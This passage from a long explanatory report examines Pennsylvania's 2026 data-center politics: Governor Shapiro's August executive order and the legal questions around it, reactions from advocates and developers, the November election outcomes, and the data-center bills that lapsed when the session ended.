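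Szybist is to ask that utilities cut power to data centers before any other customer when the grid is short of electricity, unless the data center has secured new capacity for its entire demand. This would apply in emergencies and in a "pre-emergency" stage that PJM has proposed. Utilities would also have to stop treating any data center as critical load, a category that protects customers such as hospitals from cutoffs. These rules would give developers who refused the consent agreement another reason to bring their own power.

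Shapiro's other main request is that data centers pay Pennsylvania's share of PJM's one-time purchase of new capacity to cover the 6,831 MW shortfall. He wants the PUC to protect other customers even if a data center goes bankrupt. The request would keep this purchase from adding to household bills, but it would not recover the $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of PJM's last four auctions that the market monitor attributes to data centers.

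DLA Piper describes some of these protections as already in force. In August they still depended on decisions by the PUC and, for the PJM programs, by federal regulators. The request has a good chance at the PUC, whose chairman, Stephen DeFrank, said "growth should pay for growth" when he endorsed the order at the signing.

### How close the order comes to a moratorium

Shapiro said at the signing that the state would reject any project its host community had not approved, Power Magazine reported. Aton and Marshall concluded that the order would effectively halt any project local officials opposed, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that it might block many developments.

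That overstates what local officials can do, because the order leaves the rule against exclusionary zoning in place. If a township refuses a plan that meets its ordinance, the developer can go to court, win approval and take that approval to DEP. Fair Shake and PennFuture say the order does not give communities a veto or the power to impose a moratorium. Florida, by contrast, passed a law in May that lets communities reject large data centers.

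A township that resists a project gains time. Before August, a developer could collect its state permits while the township was still deciding, then use them to press for approval. Now DEP has to withhold every permit until a local dispute is over, and if the developer has refused the consent agreement, DEP cannot start its review. An 18-month lawsuit would delay the project by at least that long, though the township might still lose.

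The comprehensive plan could give opponents a new argument, because developers do not ordinarily have to comply with such a plan the way they must comply with zoning. A township whose plan calls for preserving farmland could argue that a data center on a cornfield is inconsistent with it, even if the zoning allows one. But the order requires only "documentation" of consistency and does not specify who decides when the township and the developer disagree.

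The order hardly resembles a moratorium where a township wants a data center. In the example, the 300 MW developer who signed lost no time because DEP and the township worked at the same time. Senator Muth's bill would stop the same project even if every local official supported it, and so would New York's halt, which covers sites of 50 MW or more. Construction Dive quotes Trent Cotney, a construction lawyer, who expected Pennsylvania's order to slow some projects "particularly at the front end" but did not consider it a ban.

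According to Axios' *Shapiro puts new guardrails on Pa. data centers* (2026), the administration expected most developers to have difficulty qualifying. Developers don't have to qualify, but if they did, the standards would amount to a near halt on development. An executive order is also easier to undo than a law, because the governor or a successor can amend or rescind it.

### Praise from some, 'hell no' from others

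Groups that had backed the House bills mostly welcomed the order. Dawone Robinson of the Natural Resources Defense Council called it "a strong start". Katie Blume, who had dismissed the repeal of the tax exemption as the bare minimum, praised the order for steering developers toward clean energy. Fair Shake and PennFuture considered it a constructive step within the limits of a governor's power, but they objected that health and environmental protections should not depend on companies volunteering and still wanted the legislature to act.

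Better Path Coalition and No False Climate Solutions PA were far more hostile. In a letter on August 26, they gave Shapiro until September 3 to answer a long list of questions, including whether towns now had a right of refusal and what would protect them from lawsuits. They also pointed out that DEP could have its permits ready on the day a township approved a project, so residents might have to appeal the local approval and the state permits at the same time. Appeals cost money, and the order gives residents no extra time or help.

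The letter also quotes Shapiro saying at the signing that he was "a hell no" on a developer's project in Montgomery County and on many others. It asks him for the list of projects he opposes. The order contains no such list and no procedure for the governor to reject a project that has met state and local rules. The developer could cite his remark in court as evidence that the state had decided against the project before reviewing the application.

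Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor, called for a pause on all new data center development and accused Shapiro of reversing himself as public opinion shifted. According to *Gov Shapiro signs data center executive order* (2026), Shapiro said circumstances had changed since he welcomed Amazon in 2025, because speculative projects were now "swamping our commonwealth".

The Data Center Coalition said it shared the governor's goals but that the state should not change the rules "midstream" for companies that had already invested. The addendum for existing projects addresses part of that complaint. Rob Bair of the building trades council supported the order, as did the township supervisors' association, whose director valued its emphasis on local decisions.

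Shapiro blamed Senate Republicans for making the order necessary, though their leader, Joe Pittman, said in August that other legislation was under way. The Senate could have passed House Bill 2650 or written stricter terms of its own, and either would have given the standards a stronger legal basis.

Meyer (2026) concluded in Spotlight PA's *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* that the governor was betting developers would not choose the slower route for its easier terms. That bet is reasonable for companies racing to open AI data centers, but it also depends on the tax exemption. Nearly every legislator supported repealing the exemption in June, and if a repeal passes, the only disadvantage of refusing GRID will be the delay.

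### Whether the order would survive in court

The tax condition is probably the weakest provision legally. A 2021 law created the exemption and set the terms for getting it. In May the administration asked the legislature to change that law so that developers would need GRID certification. In August it imposed much the same condition through Department of Revenue guidelines, citing the department's authority to prescribe forms and procedures. A developer could argue that this authority doesn't cover a requirement to buy 300 MW of new capacity.

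The permit rules have better legal support. The planning code directs state agencies to consider local plans and zoning when they review permits, and lets them rely on both. But some environmental programs require DEP to decide within a fixed time. Bockis and colleagues ask whether DEP could lawfully deny an application because the order had kept it from starting the review. Shapiro's lawyers anticipated this problem and included a clause saying that the order does not override any law. If the order conflicts with a legal deadline, the deadline should apply, and the slower route would be less of a penalty for those permits.

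Bockis and colleagues also raise the state constitution's environmental rights. Under the order, a township usually has to approve a data center before DEP sets its permit conditions, and may have to do so before DEP has studied the pollution at all. So a small township could make its most important decision without the state's expertise. The signing route reduces this problem because DEP can at least review the applications while the township deliberates.

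Developers who sign agree not to appeal the agreement's contents, so a lawsuit is more likely to come from one who refuses. In early September, Quigley told the Altoona Mirror that the question of the governor's authority "isn't necessarily set" (*New Shapiro order could face challenges*, 2026). He predicted a challenge but did not describe one that a developer had filed.

### The first months

By late August, the administration had put the simplest parts of the order in place: the template, the map and the new tax guidelines. The consent agreements are harder to judge because DEP negotiates each one separately. Bockis and colleagues expect the first few to shape what the agency accepts in later ones. Fair Shake and PennFuture were not sure the public could read the agreements without a records request.

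In September Sam Robinson, Shapiro's deputy chief of staff, presented the order in slides titled *Executive Order 2026-05 Protecting Pennsylvania Consumers from Data Center Impacts*. In them, he said that the agreements had "some flexibility built in" and that the order did not apply to related infrastructure that is not itself a data center. He did not say how many agreements had been signed.

The infrastructure exemption could matter more than the flexibility. The order covers permits "in connection with a data center project", which seems to include a gas plant built to power one. If DEP treats the plant as separate infrastructure, it could review and issue the plant's air permit before the township approves the data center. For several of the largest campuses, the power plant would be the main source of air pollution.

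Developers kept applying, and the number of projects in permitting rose from 20 in August to about 25 in November. That count does not show how many of the developers had agreed to the GRID requirements.

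## October to December 2026: the election and the end of the session

On October 6, 2026, four weeks before the election, opponents of data centers filled the capitol rotunda and called on the legislature and Governor Shapiro to enact a moratorium. Both chambers were in session that day. But legislators had been away from Harrisburg for about two and a half months after the July budget, and no major data center bill had received serious discussion since then, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Disgust, frustration, concern over data centers unleashed in Capitol* (2026).

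Karen Feridun of the Better Path Coalition was a lead organizer. Speakers also came from Ohio Valley Allies; Make the Road Pennsylvania, which had joined the April march; and Green Amendments for the Generations, which campaigns for environmental rights in state constitutions. Stuart Day, a farmer from western Pennsylvania, called the construction boom an "economic colonization of rural America". Teofilo Reyes of Make the Road repeated his group's objection to Palantir's work for the federal government. Maya van Rossum, the founder of Green Amendments, said people were offended that developers kept "declaring they have rights". The state's rule against exclusionary zoning does give developers some rights, which is one reason the groups wanted the state to act.

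In April the marchers had asked for a bill that had no text. By October, Senator Katie Muth's bill for a three-year halt had been in a Senate committee for four months. New York had imposed a one-year halt, and Pennsylvania had a reporting law and Governor Shapiro's August order. Feridun said the order was "not even close to providing the protections that we need". Speakers repeatedly mentioned Shapiro, often accusing him of encouraging the boom before he changed course.

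### Shapiro, Garrity and the length of a pause

Shapiro and his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, had both praised Amazon's $20 billion plan in 2025, but by summer 2026 each was accusing the other of flip-flopping. Data centers were a weak spot for Shapiro, an otherwise popular governor. White reports in *Data centers are ‘redefining’ midterm races across Pennsylvania* that in Quinnipiac's July poll, 24% of Pennsylvania voters approved of how he was handling data centers, 34% disapproved, and the rest took neither side.

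Garrity ran an ad claiming that Shapiro's administration had sped up Amazon's permits because data center developers gave money to his campaign. Her staff named the donors, but White found that each was a frequent political donor with many other interests before the state.

The candidates' positions had more in common than their ads suggested, as Huangpu shows in a comparison of the two:

| | Shapiro | Garrity |
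|---|---|---|
| Halt on development | None proposed | A pause, but not for three years or longer |
| Power supply | New capacity from developers who sign a state agreement | New capacity from every data center |
| Clean energy | Included in his standards for developers | No requirement, and more use of natural gas |
| Sales tax exemption | Only for developers who meet his standards | Repeal |
| Location | Local officials decide | Former industrial sites, not farmland |

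Garrity wanted the pause to last "however long it takes" for townships to update their zoning and plan for emergencies. She distinguished this from a moratorium, which she called "a definitive period of time". But a pause with no end date could last longer than Muth's 36-month moratorium if townships were slow to finish that work.

Sam Robinson, Shapiro's deputy chief of staff, said the administration opposed telling developers that there was "nowhere" they could build, and he wanted to leave decisions about location to local officials. That is a good argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a temporary halt, after which construction could resume.

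### Both parties run against data centers

White reviewed campaign materials from potentially competitive legislative districts and found mentions of data centers in at least 20 races. Candidates of both parties usually connected the issue to electric bills and accused their opponents of being close to developers.

In Senate District 24, northwest of Philadelphia, developers had proposed two data centers in Limerick Township, of 2.8 million and 1.8 million square feet. In an ad, a progressive group attacked the Republican incumbent, Tracy Pennycuick, for backing faster data center permits. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee responded that her challenger, Chris Thomas, was "bankrolled" by "data center insiders".

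The evidence for the second ad was weak. Thomas had consulted for an engineering firm that once advised on an Amazon proposal, but his disclosure forms did not describe his work, and his campaign said he did it years after the Amazon project. The charge against Pennycuick was better supported because she had sponsored such legislation, according to WHYY's *How data centers could impact the control of the Pa. legislature* (2026). Chrissie Dziembowski, who lives about a mile from each of the proposed sites, told WHYY that the issue was "nonpartisan".

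### Rosemary Brown and Brian Wrightson

Republican Senator Rosemary Brown was one of the legislature's most active supporters of a statewide halt. She had cosponsored Muth's bill and, in June, tried in committee to replace the text of a milder bill with that of Muth's. Her district, the 40th, covers part of the Poconos and much of the area around Scranton, including Archbald and its six proposed data center campuses. In a campaign video, she supported a moratorium until the state could protect her constituents.

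Her Democratic challenger, Brian Wrightson, wanted the state to ban data centers altogether and told White that a moratorium would be only a beginning. He owned a technology infrastructure company and had been a director of emergency services for the Red Cross. He doubted there was enough demand to justify so many projects and thought small towns were unprepared for so much growth. He also said no one knew what would happen if a data center caught fire.

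Brown had also announced a package of bills in February. It would have required an independent review of each developer's water plan, ordered a legislative study of data centers and stopped municipalities from rezoning residential land for them. As of August 20 she had not introduced any of the bills, which made it easier for Wrightson to argue that she was slow to act.

The candidates also argued over donations. Brown had accepted $5,000 from James Marzolino, a data center developer who gave to politicians of both parties. Her campaign pointed to Wrightson's money from trade unions, which generally support data centers, and to two $500 gifts from people at companies that may advise developers. These donations are poor evidence of how either would vote, since Brown had already backed a halt and Wrightson wanted a ban.

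Voters who cared most about data centers therefore chose between two opponents of the industry. One had a record of trying to stop it, but her party's leaders had kept most of the House's bills from a vote. Wrightson won the election.

### The November 3 results

Shapiro defeated Garrity in a landslide, according to unofficial results in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Shapiro gains powerful trifecta as Democrats win both House and Senate* (2026). The article also reports that Democrats won both chambers, giving them a trifecta (control of the governorship, House and Senate) in Pennsylvania for the first time in more than 30 years.

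Republicans went into the election with 27 Senate seats to the Democrats' 23. Democrats won four Republican seats and lost one of their own, so they will have a 26-24 majority in January.

Democrats also increased their majority in the House. The day after the election, they had 111 seats and Republicans had 88, with four races undecided. Two days later, only the race in Lancaster County's 41st District was undecided, according to White (2026) in *Lancaster County 41st District race remains unresolved*. On November 18, Walker (2026) reported in *Razor-close Pennsylvania state House election may be heading to a recount* that Democrat Brad Chambers led Republican Brett Miller there by 28 votes when voters petitioned for a recount.

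The Express' *Environmentalists outline blue-trifecta energy priorities in Capitol rally* (2026) puts the new House majority at 13 seats, apparently including the 41st. This must be the number of seats beyond those needed for control, because Democrats already led by 23 seats when they had 111. They would therefore finish with 114 or 115 of the 203 seats.

### Did data centers decide the election?

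The day after the vote, Wrightson called data centers "the biggest issue in northeastern Pennsylvania". Two other Democrats who beat Republican senators, Mark Pinsley and Eileen Hartnett Albillar, said data centers were among the top issues in their districts, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Disgust with data centers played huge role in state Senate flip* (2026). Rizzo's *Data Center Outrage Swept Pennsylvania Democrats Into Office. What Comes Next?* (2026) also describes opposition to data centers as central to the winning campaigns.

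Candidates who won after campaigning against data centers have an interest in calling the result a mandate to stop them, but the District 16 race was close enough that the issue could have decided it. In that district, in Lehigh and Bucks counties, Pinsley beat Republican Jarrett Coleman by 63,302 votes to 60,201 in the unofficial count. If 1,551 of Pinsley's voters, about one in 80 of the people who voted for either candidate, had chosen Coleman instead, Coleman would have kept his seat and the Senate would have split 25-25.

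The same is true of any other issue that moved a few voters. Democrats also did very well nationally, winning at least 258 of the 435 seats in the U.S. House, their best result in 34 years, according to *North Carolina victory gives Democrats historic House majority* (Phillips, 2026). A swing of that size could have defeated several Republican state senators in close districts even if no one had proposed a data center in Pennsylvania.

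The governor's race is also hard to explain as a vote against data centers. Shapiro had recruited Amazon and opposed a pause, and more voters disapproved than approved of his record on the issue. He still easily beat Garrity, who wanted to pause development. Voters may have trusted his August order more than her promise, but it is more likely that most were voting on other things.

The Republican losses do not show that voters chose a halt over regulation. Coleman lost after sponsoring the Senate bill to let municipalities stop applications for up to 18 months, and Brown lost after cosponsoring the three-year halt. If the data center issue hurt them, voters must have blamed their party, preferred an opponent with an even firmer position, or not known about their bills.

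Before the election, pollster Chris Borick told White that data centers might not be a leading concern for people living far from a project, but were "likely to be very impactful" in close races. Lounsberry (2026), in *Data Centers Are ‘Front and Center’ in Pennsylvania’s Competitive Congressional Elections*, found the likely effect on the elections unclear because opposition to data centers had spread in both parties.

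Borick's view fits the results best. Data centers probably helped Wrightson, who made them his main issue in a district with dozens of proposals. They are a much weaker explanation for Shapiro's landslide or the Democratic gains in the House. A better test would compare the change in the vote since 2022 in townships facing a data center proposal with the change in similar townships that had none.

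### The bills that lapsed on November 30

Under the state constitution, a legislature lasts only as long as its House members' two-year terms, which ended on November 30. Bills that had not become law by then lapsed. In mid-November, Rizzo was already describing several data center bills as having fallen short, and there was no sign of a late vote on any of them.

| Bill | Main purpose | Furthest point reached |
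|---|---|---|
| House Bill 1834 | Protect other customers from data centers' power costs | Passed the House |
| House Bill 2150 | Annual energy and water reports | Passed the House; similar rules became law in the July budget |
| House Bill 2151 | Model zoning ordinance | Passed the House |
| House Bill 2246 | Review of water use before construction | Passed the House |
| House Bill 2359 | Ban on nondisclosure agreements with municipalities | Passed the House |
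| House Bill 2650 | Write the governor's standards into law | Passed the House |
| House Bill 2198 | Repeal the sales tax exemption | Passed the House |
| House Bill 1667 | Repeal the exemption along with other tax changes | Passed both chambers in different forms |
| House Bill 2496 | Optional local pause of 180 days | Passed the House and a Senate committee |
| Senate Bill 1345 | Optional local halt of up to 18 months | Passed two Senate committees |
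| Senate Bill 1359 | Statewide halt of three years | No committee vote on the bill itself |

LegiScan's *Pennsylvania Legislature* lists another bill, House Bill 2888, dated November 4, the day after the election. It would have required "hyperscale" data centers to submit plans for energy, water and regional benefits, and allowed payments as an alternative. With less than four weeks left in the session, the bill had no realistic chance of passing, though its sponsors could use it as a draft for 2027.

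Sponsors can reintroduce any of these bills after the new legislature meets on January 5, 2027, but each will get a new number and start again in committee. The House voted 201-1 for local pauses, but it will have to vote again on any reintroduced bill. The July reporting law stays in force, and so does Shapiro's August order unless he or a court changes it.

### What Democrats plan to pass

The day after the election, Shapiro promised quick action on the minimum wage, mass transit, housing, reproductive rights and lawsuits by survivors of child sexual abuse. Data centers were not on his list. Senator Jay Costa, whom Democrats are likely to make the Senate's top officer, told the Williamsport Sun-Gazette that the Republican Senate had failed to act on more than 200 House bills in two years, but he did not single out the data center bills. He said his caucus would be the governor's "partner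 going forward".

Senator Carolyn Comitta said an early task would be to look at environmental bills that had passed the House and stalled in the Senate (Altoona Mirror, *State Democrat trifecta boosts renewable energy legislation hopes*, 2026). She is the senior Democrat on the committee that held House Bill 2150, so she is in a good position to lead the committee in January. The Senate Democrats' wider energy plans include more renewable power, a cap on carbon emissions and an update to the state's energy efficiency law. Representative Elizabeth Fiedler, who chairs the House Energy Committee and helped write House Bill 1834, called the trifecta a "huge opportunity" for new legislation (Seal, *In Pennsylvania, Democratic Lawmakers Want to ‘Act Quickly’ on Clean Energy*, 2026).

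On November 17, PennFuture and Conservation Voters of Pennsylvania presented an agenda for the first 100 days of the session. They wanted developers to pay the full cost of connecting data centers to the grid and to supply their own power. They also wanted to ban nondisclosure agreements between technology companies and government officials. PennFuture's president, Patrick O'Donnell, complained to The Express that there had been "no hearings" in the Senate on the House bills in the agenda. In June, a Senate committee had approved the House's local pause bill, but his complaint was fair for most of the other bills.

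The new members' goals, as Rizzo reports them, overlap with that agenda but go further. They include studies of environmental effects, repeal of the tax exemption, moratoriums and more power for municipalities to reject projects. Hartnett Albillar wanted to give towns time to revisit their ordinances and decide "if, when and how" they would accept data centers, which sounds closer to a local pause than to a statewide ban.

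Wrightson and David Masur, executive director of the advocacy group PennEnvironment, also want to change the Municipalities Planning Code so that towns can refuse data centers. This could help more than a temporary halt, because a town's power to refuse would not expire. But the ban on exclusionary zoning comes from state supreme court decisions as well as the code, and a new law might not be enough to override those decisions.

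### The votes for a three-year halt

Wrightson told Rizzo that he would support either a 180-day local pause or a three-year statewide one. He would also like a retroactive pause on projects already underway. Muth's bill would block new permits for those projects without revoking the ones they have. If the state also stopped construction it had already approved, developers could show larger losses and would have a stronger claim for compensation.

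His victory does not bring Muth's bill closer to a majority, because he is replacing Brown, who had cosponsored it. Comitta also cosponsored it, but she first wants to examine bills that the House has passed, and this is not one of them. Democratic Senator Patty Kim thought three years was too long, and the building trades unions, which oppose a halt, have influence with other Democrats.

The Democrats will have exactly enough senators to pass a bill, so if one of them votes no, they will need a Republican vote. Caruso and White (2026) explain in *Who are the key legislators in PA Democrats' trifecta?* that the Democratic lieutenant governor, Austin Davis, can break ties only on procedural questions. They also describe a caucus divided between younger progressives and older moderates. House Bill 1834 or a local pause might win a few Republican votes to make up for Democratic defections. A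 three-year halt would have more trouble, because members of both parties voted it down in committee in June.

Shapiro could also veto a halt, and an override would take 34 votes in the Senate and 136 in the House. He had not proposed or endorsed any pause before the election, and his order lets projects proceed where local officials approve them. In October, Seal's *With a Trifecta, Pennsylvania Democrats Would Pass Energy Reforms* (2026) raised the possibility that the governor would be "the limiting factor" on his party's environmental plans. Shapiro is a possible candidate for president in 2028, according to Axios' *The stakes of Josh Shapiro's data center pivot* (2026). That gives him reason to respond to voters' anger about data centers without alienating the unions whose members build them.

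Shapiro's first conflict with the new legislature may be over the sales tax exemption. Democrats can now repeal it without accepting the Republican tax cuts that came with repeal in June, but Shapiro wants to keep it as a reward for developers who meet his standards. Both chambers passed repeals in June with more than enough votes to override a veto, but many of the Democrats who supported them may be less willing to vote against a governor of their own party who has just won in a landslide.
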